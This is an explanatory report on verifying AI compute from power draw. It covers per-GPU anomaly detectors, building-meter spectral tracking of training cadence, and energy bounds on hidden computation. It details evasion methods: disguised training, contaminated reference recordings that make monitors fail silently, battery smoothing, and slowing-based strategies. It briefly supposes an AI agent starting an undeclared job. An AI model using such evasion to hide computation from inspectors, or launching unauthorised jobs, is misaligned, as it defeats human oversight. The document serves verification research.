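Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one H200 for 23.4 hours, in 62 runs over several days. Every AI run used the same small language model, which had 168 million weights. The declared work was decode, prefill and idle time. The other runs contained ordinary training, five kinds of disguised training, and work unrelated to AI. The instrument took about 200,000 readings a second, and a program summarised each five-second window as 25 features adapted from Gargiulo and Kulp's.

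The detector is an isolation forest, which learns what is normal from normal examples alone. Like a random forest, it contains many trees, but it chooses its splits at random and needs no labels. To build a tree, a program takes windows of declared work, picks a random feature, and splits the windows into two groups at a random cut-off between that feature's lowest and highest values. The program keeps splitting the groups in the same way, and windows that differ from the rest soon end up alone in a group.

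Suppose 99 windows have values between 1 and 2 for some feature and one window has a value of 10. A random cut between 1 and 10 has an eight-in-nine chance of landing above 2, which isolates the outlying window immediately. Isolating one of the other 99 usually takes many more cuts. To score a new window, the program passes it down all 500 trees and averages the number of cuts along its path. A window with a low average is unusual and gets a high score.

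The detector also needs a threshold, the score above which it flags a window. Kimpson set it using separate recordings of declared work, choosing the score that only the top 5% of their windows exceed. The reference therefore consists of a learning set, from which the program builds the trees, and a threshold set.

The check flagged every window from runs in which training shared the chip with declared inference, and at least 99.9% of windows for each of the other disguises. On a separate test day, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of decode windows and 0.1% of idle ones. These rates are well below 5% because the unusually noisy idle recording in the threshold set raised the threshold.

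Kimpson also ran the check continuously over the test day, which contained 192 episodes of training hidden inside declared inference, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes. Four were incomplete in the recordings. The monitor found all of the other 188, with a median delay of 3 seconds. Kimpson's count of 188 includes 47 episodes that began while an alarm was already active, probably because of the previous episode.

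A trained classifier did almost as well on the same recordings. Kimpson built it to Gargiulo and Kulp's design, using labelled examples from the same GPU and leaving out whichever disguise was under test. Like the signature check, the classifier found all 188 episodes, although it caught only 76% of windows in its weakest run. It raised three alarms during declared decode, while the signature check raised none. On this evidence, the signature check's main advantage is that nobody has to collect examples of training or guess what disguises an operator might use.

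But the signature check's alarms are less specific than the classifier's. Work unrelated to AI kept the check in alarm 99.8% of the time but didn't trigger the classifier. Hidden training, open training and non-AI work all scored between 0.66 and 0.71 on the check, so the score can't be used to tell them apart. The check also flagged a run that calculated weight updates but discarded them, so no model changed. An alarm means only that the chip is doing something the operator didn't declare. Kimpson compares it to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation but may have an innocent explanation.

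### From flagged windows to an alarm

A new five-second window begins every second, and the monitor raises an alarm when the detector flags at least three of five consecutive windows. The alarm ends after five consecutive unflagged windows.

If the detector flagged 0.6% of permitted windows independently of one another, the chance of three or more flags in five would be tiny. There are ten ways to choose three windows out of five, five ways to choose four, and one way to choose all five, so the probability is

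10 × 0.006³ × 0.994² + 5 × 0.006⁴ × 0.994 + 0.006⁵ ≈ 0.0000021,

or about 2 in a million. With one check every second, this would mean roughly one false alarm every five days.

The windows are not independent, however, because neighbouring windows share four of their five seconds, and all five windows in a group share one second. A brief disturbance in that second could make the detector flag all of them. If five consecutive windows always gave the same result, the chance of an alarm would equal the chance of a single flag, 0.6%, which is nearly 3,000 times the figure for independent windows. The true chance must lie between these two figures.

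In Kimpson's recordings of five decode runs, the detector wrongly flagged 5 of 850 windows, and each was the first window of its run. A data centre that often starts and stops jobs might therefore get more false alarms than one that runs the same job all day.

Windows that don't overlap would make the flags more independent, but collecting three would take 15 seconds. Overlapping windows allow a 3-second delay, which is about the shortest possible under this rule with a new window every second. The exact rule mattered little in Kimpson's tests. Versions requiring anything from two flags in three windows to five in five all found every hidden episode, with at most two false alarms during decode and four while the chip was idle.

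With the standard rule, the monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The alarm came during the 8.35 hours when the chip was idle. There were no alarms during decode, but decode lasted only 0.475 hours, which is too short to rule out a high rate. If alarms came at random at 6.3 an hour, there would still be a 5% chance of seeing none in that time. The data are therefore compatible with as many as 150 false alarms a day on a chip that only decodes.

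### When the reference recording is wrong

A signature check can fail because inspectors left a permitted job out of the reference, or because the operator secretly ran training while they were recording the reference. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, in which the monitor raises alarms during declared work, from silent ones, in which it misses hidden training. The table shows what happened when Kimpson changed the reference.

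| Reference | Effect on detecting training | Effect on declared work | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Finds all 188 hidden episodes | One alarm in 8.8 hours | None |
| Decode only, in both sets | Still flags training | In alarm for 99.97% of idle time | Loud |
| Decode only in the learning set, decode and idle in the threshold set | Misses all 188 hidden episodes | No alarms | Silent |
| Training makes up 5% of the threshold set | Misses the best-hidden run completely | Fewer flags than before | Silent |
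| Training makes up 7% of the learning set | Misses full fine-tuning, still flags LoRA | Fewer flags than before | Silent |

If a job is missing from both sets, the detector treats it as undeclared and raises a false alarm. This is inconvenient, but inspectors would soon notice, for example, that the alarm went off whenever the chip was idle, and they could record the missing job.

If the job is missing only from the learning set, the detector still scores it as unusual, but its high scores now help set the threshold. In Kimpson's test, this raised the threshold from 0.629 to 0.786, above every score that hidden training received. The same thing could happen without any cheating if inspectors used different recordings for the two sets, and they couldn't tell from the lack of alarms that their monitor had failed.

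A little training is enough to contaminate the threshold set. The threshold is the score that 5% of the windows exceed, so once training makes up 5% of them, the threshold falls among the scores of the training windows. In Kimpson's test, this took 18 windows, or 90 seconds of recording. If the learning set contains training, the detector instead learns to treat training as normal.

Inspectors can protect the recording by witnessing it, with enough access to be sure that the chip runs only the declared job. They also need to record on several days. A reference that Kimpson built from about four minutes of a single decode run flagged 29% of decode windows from other days and 11% of those from the rest of the same run. The full reference, which covered several days, flagged 0.6% of decode windows on the test day.

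Inspectors can test a running monitor with a job that they know to be training. In Kimpson's recordings, a working monitor flagged 100% of ordinary training and the one with idle in the wrong set flagged 0.17%, so a single test would have exposed that problem. Ordinary training is too easy to detect to expose every problem, though. When training made up 5% of the threshold set, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the best-hidden run completely. The test job therefore has to be about as hard to detect as the training that inspectors are worried about, so a verifier needs some examples of disguised training to check the detector, even if not to build it.

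### Published classifiers on new declared work

A trained classifier's results also depend on which permitted jobs were in its training data. Kimpson rebuilt two of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifiers from their published recordings and tested both on the new recordings. The original classifier learned only from ordinary work, while the hardened one also learned from disguised training. The table shows how often each classifier gave the label "training".

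| Actual work | Original classifier | Hardened classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100% | 100% |
| Declared decode | 0% | 0% |
| Declared prefill | 2.4% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, best-hidden run | 0% | 100% |
| Training beside inference, other two runs | 100% | 100% |

The hardened classifier caught all the hidden training but also flagged every window that contained only prompt processing (prefill). The original classifier accepted nearly all of the prefill but missed the best-hidden training run entirely. An inspector could not have predicted either result from the original recordings. An average could also have hidden the hardened classifier's problem, because it flagged only 16.7% of all declared inference. That figure was low because the recordings contained five times as much output generation (decode) as prefill.

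The comparison is somewhat unfair to Gargiulo and Kulp. Kimpson's instrument recorded at a lower rate and without the filter that normally removes frequencies too high for it to measure. The rebuilt classifier reached 91% accuracy on the original recordings, compared with the published 97%. Kimpson's model was also much smaller than any of Gargiulo and Kulp's. But a real inspector would meet unfamiliar models and imperfect instruments too, so the result is a reason not to assume that one laboratory's accuracy figure holds elsewhere.

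The signature check had the same problem with unfamiliar work. It flagged 100% of prefill when the reference left prefill out. But a flag would only have meant that the chip was doing something inspectors hadn't recorded, whereas the hardened classifier misclassified prefill as training.

### One chip and one small model

Real inference varies much more than Kimpson's declared work did. A commercial provider may serve many models to a changing number of users. Wang and colleagues found that when a server handles a fixed number of requests at once, its power rises and falls with a period close to the time each request takes. That time depends largely on the length of the answer, so a reference made with short answers might not match the same model writing long ones. Kimpson did not test how the reference would have to grow with the number of declared jobs. The test day also included no prefill,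 so the false-alarm rate for new recordings of prefill is unknown.

The 99.9% detection rate also can't be compared with Gargiulo and Kulp's 48–88%, because Kimpson didn't test their hardest disguise. No one adjusted a disguise to get past the signature check, and the margin was thin even so. The lowest score in the best-hidden run was 0.658, and the threshold could plausibly have been as high as 0.641 because it depended so heavily on two short recordings.

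In both experiments, a person was hiding training from an inspector, and neither involved an AI agent acting on its own. If an agent started an undeclared job on a chip reserved for inference, a signature check should detect the job, training or otherwise, provided the job loaded the chip differently from the declared inference. A laboratory monitoring its own agents would also find it easier to make a reliable reference recording, since it controls the chips and has no reason to contaminate the recording.

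Large training runs use thousands of GPUs, and neither experiment used one probe to measure several chips at once. Putting a probe on every chip would mean installing and protecting a lot of equipment. That is one reason to consider a single meter for a whole building, the subject of *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026).

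## Power measured at the building's meter

One meter on the supply to a building, or to a row of racks, could replace thousands of coils. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Mauricio Baker and Emlyn Graham describe a detector that needs about two readings a second from such a meter, compared with about 200,000 in Kimpson's experiment on a single GPU. The detector looks for a rhythm that a large training run creates in the whole building's power draw. Its results so far come from simulated power data, though a few measurements from real sites give some idea of how realistic the simulation is.

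### Why the chips rise and fall together

In a large training run, each GPU processes its own share of the data and calculates how the weights should change. The GPUs must then combine their results before any can start on the next share. While they exchange data, their arithmetic units are mostly idle. In *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters*, Choukse, Warrier and colleagues (2025), of Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA, report that a GPU draws close to its maximum power while it computes, and that its power can fall almost to the idle level during the exchange. One round of computing and exchanging is an iteration, and the iteration cadence is the rate at which iterations repeat, often about once a second.

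In *EasyRider*, Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues (2026) put the drop in an NVIDIA H100's power draw at about 80% when it switches from computing to communicating. They estimate that a job on 50,000 GPUs might draw 35 megawatts while computing and 7 while communicating.

Inference has no such common rhythm. Separate groups of chips answer different users, and the software on each group adds and removes requests at every step. GPUs therefore move quickly between prefill, decode and idling. *From Servers to Sites* (2026) concludes that a building's total demand depends on how much these changes coincide. According to *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026), fewer servers may work in step during inference, which makes the power swings smaller.

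Suppose the power draw of 10,000 GPUs swings by 100 watts each. If they swing in step, the building's power draw swings by a megawatt. If they swing independently, most of the swings cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of GPUs. The building's power draw then swings by about 10 kilowatts, a hundredth as much.

The average level of power reveals much less. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, measured a machine with eight H100s. It drew a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a model with 13 billion weights, and 7.97 kilowatts during a stress test that involved no training. They took one reading a minute, which is often enough to measure energy use but far too slow to show the cadence.

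### Spectra and lines

Any recording of power over time equals a sum of smooth waves with different frequencies. A spectrum is a graph of how much power each frequency contributes. In a spectrum of sound, rushing water covers a wide range of frequencies, whereas a steady hum appears as a narrow peak, which engineers call a spectral line.

A training run with iterations of 1.1 seconds produces a line near 0.9 Hz in the spectrum of the power draw. It also produces weaker lines at multiples of that frequency, because the power drops abruptly instead of following a smooth wave. Inference raises the spectrum over a broad range of frequencies without producing a strong line.

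The iteration rate of a training run drifts because each iteration lasts as long as the slowest GPU takes. One overheated chip or congested link can slow the whole run for anywhere from tens of seconds to hours. Over several minutes, this drift spreads the signal across many frequencies, so the spectrum of a long recording no longer has a tall peak that would reveal the run.

### Following a line that moves

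Kimpson, Baker and Graham borrowed a solution from passive sonar and the search for gravitational waves, where researchers also look for faint tones of changing pitch. Their detector cuts a 300-second recording into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds, with a new frame starting every 8 seconds.

The detector then takes the spectrum of each frame. A 16-second frame can separate frequencies one-sixteenth of a hertz apart, so the search range of 0.3 to 1.7 Hz contains 23 frequency steps, called bins. The result is a grid with 36 columns for time and 23 rows for frequency.

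Next, the detector compares each bin with the rest of its frame:

L = ln(power in the bin ÷ median power of all 23 bins in that frame)

A bin with typical power has a contrast L of 0, and a bin with 7.4 times that power has an L of 2. Dividing by the median keeps a general rise in the building's activity from looking like a line.

Finally, the detector looks for the best path across the grid, with one bin in each frame. The score of the recording is

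V = (1/N) × max [ Σ L(kⱼ, j) − λ Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ].

N is the number of frames, j is the frame number, and kⱼ is the bin that the path occupies in frame j. The first sum is the total contrast along the path. The second is the total number of bins the path moves between frames, and λ, which the researchers set to 1, is the penalty for each bin moved. "Max" means the detector uses the path with the highest total. Dividing by N gives an average per frame, so recordings of different lengths are comparable.

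The penalty lets the path follow a real line without jumping to noise. Suppose the next contrast is 0.5 in the path's present bin and 2 in the neighbouring bin. Moving gains 1.5, which is more than the penalty of 1, so moving is better. If the neighbour's contrast were only 1.2, moving would gain 0.7, and staying would be better.

There are about 10^49 possible paths, too many to check one by one. Dynamic programming avoids this by keeping only the best path that ends in each bin. For every bin in the next frame, the program takes the scores of the 23 saved paths, subtracts the penalty for moving to that bin, and keeps the path with the highest score. This takes 529 comparisons per frame, or fewer than 20,000 for the whole recording, and it still finds the best path exactly.

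The detector finds a best path even in pure noise, so it needs a threshold. The researchers simulated many recordings of permitted work and set the threshold at about 0.91, a score that only 1% of them exceed. One example of inference scored 0.73.

### Detection in simulated buildings

In the simulated building, one main job accounts for 90% of peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs share the rest. The permitted version has the same small jobs, but its main job is inference. The detector therefore has to identify a large training run when the small jobs already add weak training rhythms to the power signal.

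The tracker found every main training run when the cadence drifted by up to 0.4 Hz. It found 99% at a drift of 0.8 Hz and 96% at 1.5 Hz, an extreme case in which the drift is as large as the fastest cadence in the simulation. A test for a peak at one fixed frequency found 98% of runs when the cadence didn't drift, but only 59% at a drift of 0.1 Hz and 23% at 0.4 Hz. A second fixed-frequency test never found more than 3%.

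Kimpson, Baker and Graham also calculated how well an almost ideal detector would do if it were given the typical spectra of both kinds of work, which an inspector at a real site wouldn't have. That detector found every run, so the tracker loses at most four percentage points by working without those spectra.

### What the meter needs

A meter usually reports the average power over a short window, and averaging reduces fast swings. The share of a swing that remains is

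|sin(πfτ) ÷ (πfτ)|,

where f is the frequency of the swing and τ is the length of the window in seconds. At 0.9 Hz, a half-second window gives πfτ = 1.41. The sine of 1.41 is 0.99, so about 70% of the swing remains. A one-second window gives 2.83, whose sine is 0.31, and only 11% remains. One second covers nearly a whole cycle, so the high and low parts almost cancel.

With 20 readings a second, the tracker found 94% of runs when each reading was averaged over half a second, but only 32% when each was averaged over a full second. The H100's power counter averages over one second by default, so relying on it would reduce detection in the same way.

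The meter must also take readings often enough. It needs at least two per cycle to show a rhythm at its true frequency, so two readings a second are enough for rhythms up to 1 Hz. At that rate, faster rhythms appear at a false, lower frequency, so one of 1.3 Hz looks like one of 0.7 Hz. The tracker can still use the false line because it only has to detect that a line exists. It found nearly all runs with two readings a second, but 33% with one. Some meters filter out fast rhythms before taking a reading, and these would need about 3.4 readings a second to cover the whole search range.

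Such a meter is technically simple, but ordinary records of electricity use are too coarse. Choukse and colleagues note that utilities commonly compare planned and actual demand over intervals of 5 to 15 minutes.

### Operators who try to hide

The researchers then assumed that the operator knows the detector and its threshold, and controls everything except the meter. They simulated eight evasion strategies at 46 settings. The tracker caught at least 95% of five-minute windows at 43 of the settings. At two of the other three, one strategy hid 12% of windows but made training take 4.8 times as long, and hid 24% but made it take 2.6 times as long.

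The remaining setting belonged to a strategy that makes learning less efficient rather than slowing the chips down. The operator then needs more computation to reach the same loss, a measure of the model's errors in predicting text. The researchers later added a better-hidden variant and tested both versions on simulated runs lasting a day.

| Variant | Five-minute windows hidden | Runs caught within an hour | Runs caught within a day | Extra compute for the same loss |
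|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55% | 68% | 100% | 267% |
| Better hidden | 73% | 44% | 87% | 93% |

A 93% overhead would lengthen a 100-day run to 193 days, or require nearly twice as many chips. Most of the disguises that Gargiulo and Kulp tested on one GPU caused smaller slowdowns. The 93% estimate comes from a language model with only 30 million weights, though, and nobody has measured the overhead for a large model. Careful tuning reduced the overhead from 93% to 81%.

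At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a compliant building would set off about three alarms a day, so Kimpson, Baker and Graham combine evidence from successive windows instead of acting on single alarms. For each new window, they calculate p, roughly the share of 5,000 permitted windows that score at least as high, and multiply a running total by 1/(2√p). The total starts at 1, and the verifier raises an alarm when it passes 1,000. A typical permitted window, with p = 0.5, multiplies the total by about 0.7, and a suspicious window, with p = 0.01, multiplies it by 5.

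If a building does only permitted work, the total stays the same on average, so the chance that it ever reaches 1,000 is at most one in 1,000, however long the verifier watches. Two windows that both score above all 5,000 permitted ones are enough to trigger an alarm, so the rule could catch an undisguised run in ten minutes. In 2,000 simulated days of permitted work, the rule raised three false alarms.

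Like repeated checks on a single GPU, this rule can fail if the same permitted job keeps causing false alarms. Longer monitoring would also miss some runs. Of the 26 better-hidden runs that went undetected for a day, 25 produced no growing evidence, so this rule would probably never flag them. A more thorough calculation, which adds up all paths rather than taking only the best one, caught 36% of the better-hidden windows, compared with the tracker's 28% on the same recordings.

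All of this concerns an operator concealing a very large run. The detector is poorly suited to catching an AI agent that starts a small training job on its own, because the researchers set the threshold so that small training runs would not cause an alarm. Each of the small runs in the simulated background used about 1% of the building's peak power.

### Measurements from real sites

The training half of the simulation comes from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025), which studies how AI data centres might disturb the electricity grid. Ko and Zhu chose a rate of 0.5 to 1.5 iterations per second, with computing taking up 55–80% of each iteration and power falling by 30% on average during the exchange. They based these figures on published studies because they had no public measurements from the newest data centres.

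Choukse and colleagues published power measurements from a large training job on racks of H100s and found that the fluctuations were concentrated between 0.2 and 3 Hz, which broadly supports the choice of search range. However, Jensen and colleagues analysed a recording based on the same publication and found that its largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. That cycle is longer than one of the detector's frames, and its frequency of 0.045 Hz is far below the search range.

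The best evidence from outside a building comes from Dominion Energy, a utility in Virginia. *When AI Data Center Dynamics Shift* (Mishra, Delaree and colleagues, 2026) studied the current drawn by a 100-megawatt AI training site, using grid instruments that take 30 readings a second. The current's spectrum had lines at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz. Both are within the detector's range, although the lower one is slower than the rhythm of any main training run in the simulation. Dominion's engineers had previously mistaken a rhythm of about 0.4 Hz for grid instability, according to *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla and Yogarathnam, 2026). A utility can therefore notice a training rhythm from its side of the connection without looking for one.

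The spectrum at the Dominion site also changed abruptly every few days, and on 22 July the lines at 0.4 and 0.8 Hz disappeared. A reference recording would soon have become outdated. The line tracker should work better because it searches the whole range again in every five-minute window.

Slow iterations are a more serious gap. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) gives iteration lengths of one to ten seconds, and those longer than about 3.3 seconds repeat at frequencies below the search range. A verifier could extend the range downwards but would need longer frames, which make a drifting line harder to follow. However, the simulated drop of 30% is much smaller than the 80% that Jensen and colleagues report, so a real line may be stronger than a simulated one. Only a trial on real recordings can show which difference matters more. Kimpson, Baker and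 Graham plan one but don't yet have the equipment.

Splitting a training run between several buildings would not necessarily hide it. *Detection of Synchronized AI Data Center Load Episodes Using SCADA Telemetry* (2026) describes training jobs that span several sites and make power draw rise and fall together at different substations. It proposes a way to detect this from outside, so that grid operators can tell one large synchronised load from several unrelated ones.

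### Innocent rhythms

The detector finds a repeating schedule, and training is only one possible cause. The researchers simulated five loads that involved no training, including inference requests arriving at regular intervals, a repetitive program unrelated to AI, and a power controller that kept switching up and down. Three classifiers that used more information than the line tracker does each flagged every load at least 97% of the time.

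If two jobs produce the same power curve, no classifier that uses only the curve can tell them apart. As with the signature check, an alarm is only a reason to investigate. Some sites may also have permission to fine-tune models or train small ones, and the meter can't show which job produced a line or how much computation that job performed.

Equipment also produces lines. The power controller on a single A100 produced one between 0.31 and 0.45 Hz whenever its load varied. In a big building, many such controllers should drift out of step, so that their lines largely cancel. Mishra and colleagues found lines at intervals of 1 Hz in the voltage at a data centre that wasn't training AI. Regularly repeating voltage dips caused them. Nobody has checked whether such dips would trigger the tracker, which measures power instead of voltage.

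Researchers who search for gravitational waves keep lists of the spectral lines that their instruments produce, and ignore signals at those frequencies. Kimpson, Baker and Graham suggest a similar list for each data centre. But a list that excluded 0.31 to 0.45 Hz because of power controllers would also have excluded the 0.4 Hz line at Dominion's training site. That would have left the detector with only the weaker evidence at 0.8 Hz, or none.

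The simulated inference is another weak point. The researchers had to build it from descriptions of how inference software schedules its work, and they haven't compared it with measured power. They deliberately made its fluctuations large, which should make training harder to detect. But they gave it no regular rhythm, and the power draw of servers that handle only prefill, or process documents in bulk, might have a regular rhythm. The 1% false-alarm rate applies to the simulated inference, and the rate at a real site could be very different.

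### Batteries and other power smoothing

Utilities want to remove the same power swings that an inspector wants to see. A load that swings at certain frequencies can make generators and long transmission lines oscillate. In January 2019, a faulty generating unit in Florida swung by about 200 megawatts and caused oscillations that ended only when it went out of service. Cheerla and Yogarathnam report that Southern Company, a utility in the south-eastern United States, now limits a site's swings to 10 megawatts at frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, which includes the detector's entire search range.

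Training may still be detectable under a limit of this kind. The detector compares the strength of each frequency with the others in the same frame, so weakening all of them equally doesn't change the score until other loads or the meter's noise mask the line. In simulation, a power supply that suppressed half the swing near the cadence reduced detection by at most two percentage points. Suppressing 90–100% of the swing around 1 Hz reduced detection to 45–63%.

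Chip makers already sell hardware that smooths power draw. On NVIDIA's GB200, the operator can set a power floor, and the GPU burns extra power whenever its work would use less than that. In a simulation based on the recording from the H100 racks, Choukse and colleagues set the floor at 90% of the chip's rated power, the highest setting available, and energy use rose by 10.5%. The GPU can still briefly exceed its rating by 10%, so its power draw can still vary over a range of at least 20%. They conclude that the floor alone couldn't keep a 100-megawatt job within a 10-megawatt limit.

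The newer GB300 adds capacitors to the power supplies. NVIDIA says they store 65 joules per GPU, and reports that they cut the peak demand of one training job by 30% and largely removed variations in the power drawn from the grid. If a GPU's power fell by 1,000 watts, the capacitors could offset the drop for 65 milliseconds. That is close to the limit of about 60 milliseconds that Jensen and colleagues give, and much shorter than a typical pause between iterations. The capacitors should therefore do more to smooth the rises and falls in power than to remove the cadence. In simulation, smoothing each rise and fall over as much as a second didn't hide any runs from the tracker.

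Software can also fill the pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a program, Firefly, that gives waiting GPUs extra calculations. Firefly could raise the GPUs' power draw to the full rated level, and it slowed training by less than 5%. Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* describes another program, which reacts within milliseconds to a measure of GPU activity.

Batteries can smooth much longer changes than capacitors can. Jensen and colleagues built a 10-kilowatt prototype for a single rack, which turned a sudden 80% drop in power into a gradual change over tens of seconds. *Impact of the AI datacenter on the nearby generation plant* (2025), a Siemens Energy presentation published by the Texas grid operator, describes equipment the company offers for the grid side of the connection. Where a verifier would have to measure depends on where the smoothing happens.

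| Smoothing | Where it happens | Where a meter could still record the unsmoothed power |
|---|---|---|
| Power floor or filler calculations | In the GPU | Nowhere, since the GPU really draws the extra power |
| Capacitors in the power supply | In the rack | Between the power supply and the GPUs |
| Rack battery | In the rack | Between the battery and the GPUs |
| Site battery or grid-side equipment | Where the site connects to the grid | Between that equipment and the racks |

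Smoothing also weakens the argument that hiding training carries a heavy penalty. The 93% penalty applies to an operator who has to change the training. A large enough battery could flatten the load without slowing training, and an operator could install one for a legitimate reason, to protect the grid. Kimpson, Baker and Graham left such batteries out of their simulation. They propose putting a second meter on the battery, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training and so reveals its rhythm. This takes one extra meter if the site has a single large battery, but if every rack has its own, the verifier would need to install and protect a meter in each rack.

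## How much hidden computation a power reading leaves possible

The detectors described so far are designed to identify what kind of work a chip is doing. Some rules, such as the former US reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, depend instead on the amount of work. An inspector who already knows that a chip did the work its operator declared may still want to know how many other operations it could have performed.

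Every operation uses energy, so power draw is a possible sign of hidden computation. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) calculates how much hidden work a chip could still do while its power is metered. For NVIDIA's A100, that amount can exceed what the chip could do if it spent all its time on declared work.

### The energy argument

Training takes about three times as many operations per token as inference, so Rahman and Tajdari conclude that it also takes three times as much energy. They argue that an operator can shift this energy around or train less, but cannot avoid it. They expect energy to become more important to detectors as evaders learn to suppress other signs of training. They also cite measurements from Microsoft's Azure data centres, where inference used less power than training.

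The factor of three between training and inference holds only if the number of tokens and the energy per operation are fixed, and a power meter measures neither. A chip that trains on 1,000 tokens a second does about as many operations as one that runs inference on 3,000, so to tell them apart the inspector would need to know how many tokens the operator actually processed. The settings an operator controls can change the energy per operation by much more than a factor of three.

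### Why operations differ in energy

A chip uses energy when its transistors switch. The energy of one operation depends on how much circuitry switches and on the square of the supply voltage. Kimpson and colleagues ran the same matrix multiplication on an A100 with 60 combinations of number format, data values and data location. They could not control the voltage, so they estimated its effect from typical chips.

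| What varies | Range | Most expensive ÷ cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Number format | From 32-bit floating-point numbers to 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| Data values | From values that flip few bits to values that flip many | 1.88 |
| Data location | In the chip's cache or its main memory | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 10% either side of normal | About 1.5 (estimated) |

Shorter number formats save energy because each operation handles fewer bits. Data location mattered little here because the chip spent most of its time on arithmetic. It would probably matter more in a job limited by memory speed, such as decode.

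A chip's power draw depends on the data values it processes, even when the number of operations stays the same. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a paper on software for training language models, reviews earlier measurements of this effect. In 2022, Bhalachandra and colleagues multiplied two large matrices on an A100 and found that random values drew 67% more power than fixed ones, although the calculation ran only 4% slower. In 2024, Gregersen and colleagues found power differences of nearly 40%, with no meaningful change in running time in their main tests. A job's running time is therefore not a reliable measure of how much energy its operations need.

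Even two efficient programs that do the same work can draw the same power but run at different speeds. In *Joule is FLOP*, Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026) studied NVIDIA's B200 chip, which slows its clock when power reaches a limit of about 1,000 watts. They wrote a matrix multiplication program that moved less data than NVIDIA's own best version, used 5.6% less energy and ran 5.2% faster under the same limit. A meter would show about 1,000 watts for either program.

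Liu and colleagues also tested how well a fixed amount of energy per operation predicts the total energy that such programs use. The prediction was wrong by 5.9% on average and by 25% at worst. The average error fell to 0.7% when they added counts of events inside the chip and measurements of how voltage changes with clock speed, neither of which is available to an inspector with only an outside meter.

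### Two limits on hidden work

Kimpson and colleagues start from a simple equation for the power a chip draws:

P = rF + P₀

P is power in watts, F is operations per second, and r is the energy per operation in joules. P₀ is overhead power, such as leakage and cooling, that doesn't depend on the number of operations. The meter measures only P, and a high r with a low F can produce the same reading as a low r with a high F.

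Over a period of T seconds, the total energy E is

E = aD + bH + E₀,

where D is the number of declared operations, H is the number of hidden ones, and a and b are their average energy costs. E₀ is the overhead energy. The inspector knows D and E, but only a plausible range for a and for E₀.

Hidden work can only add energy, so the inspector should raise an alarm only if E is higher than honest work could explain. The most that honest work could use is aₘₐₓD plus the highest possible overhead. An operator who does the declared work more cheaply than that can spend the difference on hidden operations without raising an alarm. In the worst case, the declared work costs aₘᵢₙ per operation, the overhead is as low as possible, and each hidden operation costs only bₘᵢₙ. The energy then limits hidden work to

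H ≤ [(aₘₐₓ − aₘᵢₙ)D + ΔP₀T] ÷ bₘᵢₙ,

where ΔP₀ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible overhead, in watts.

To express this as a share of the machine's capacity, let M be the highest number of operations per second the chip can do in the declared number format. Its capacity over the period is MT. If h is the share of this capacity that the declared work uses, then D = hMT, and dividing by MT gives

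energy limit = h(aₘₐₓ − aₘᵢₙ) ÷ bₘᵢₙ + ΔP₀ ÷ (bₘᵢₙM).

Hidden work also needs time on the chip. Declared work takes up at least a share h of the time, which leaves at most 1 − h. Hidden work may use a faster number format, so

capacity limit = (1 − h)γ,

where γ is the chip's peak speed in the hidden format divided by M. The hidden work has to satisfy both limits, so the bound, β, is the smaller of the two.

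More declared work raises the energy limit on hidden computation, because there is more uncertainty about how much energy the declared work should have used. It also lowers the time limit, because it leaves less time for anything else. An operator can therefore hide the most work on a partly used machine.

The calculation assumes that the meter is exact and that nobody has tampered with it. It also assumes that the declared work ran in the declared format. An inspector would have to confirm this some other way, such as by re-running recorded work.

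### The bound for an A100

In the main example, the declared work uses 16-bit floating-point numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit integers. NVIDIA gives the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second for 16-bit floating-point numbers and 624 trillion for 8-bit integers, so γ is 2.

The 16-bit multiplications use 1.10–2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation. To estimate overhead, Kimpson and colleagues took 25 power readings of an idle A100, which ranged from 62.9 watts on a cold card to 96.2 watts just after a heavy job. Allowing for 5% measurement error widens the uncertainty in overhead to 41.2 watts.

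To measure the energy used by hidden operations, the researchers ran the same declared work in a series of ten-second periods and gradually added 8-bit work to the idle time. Each extra operation added 0.53 picojoules, and they used the lower end of the statistical uncertainty, 0.51. Dividing the chip's total energy by its number of operations would have given a higher figure, because the total includes energy the chip uses even when idle, which hidden operations don't increase.

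Suppose the declared work uses 42% of capacity, or 131 trillion operations a second. It would draw 287 watts at 2.19 picojoules per operation, but only 144 watts at 1.10 picojoules. The inspector has to allow for the higher figure, so if the lower one is true, 143 watts could go to hidden work. Uncertainty about overhead raises this to 184 watts, enough for about 361 trillion hidden operations a second at 0.51 picojoules each. The declared work also leaves the chip free 58% of the time. If the chip ran hidden work at 624 trillion operations a second during that time, it would average about 362 trillion a second overall. At this level of declared use, the power and time limits on hidden work are therefore about equal, at 1.16 times the declared capacity of 312 trillion operations a second.

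| Declared use of the machine | Energy limit | Capacity limit | Hidden work still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.26 | 2.00 | 0.26 |
| 20% | 0.69 | 1.60 | 0.69 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 75% | 1.86 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 2.39 | 0 | 0 |

The result can exceed 1 because capacity here means the number of 16-bit operations the chip could do in the whole period. The hidden 8-bit operations run twice as fast, so the chip can do 116% of that number in 58% of its time. If the hidden work also used 16-bit numbers, the maximum would be 0.66, at 34% declared use.

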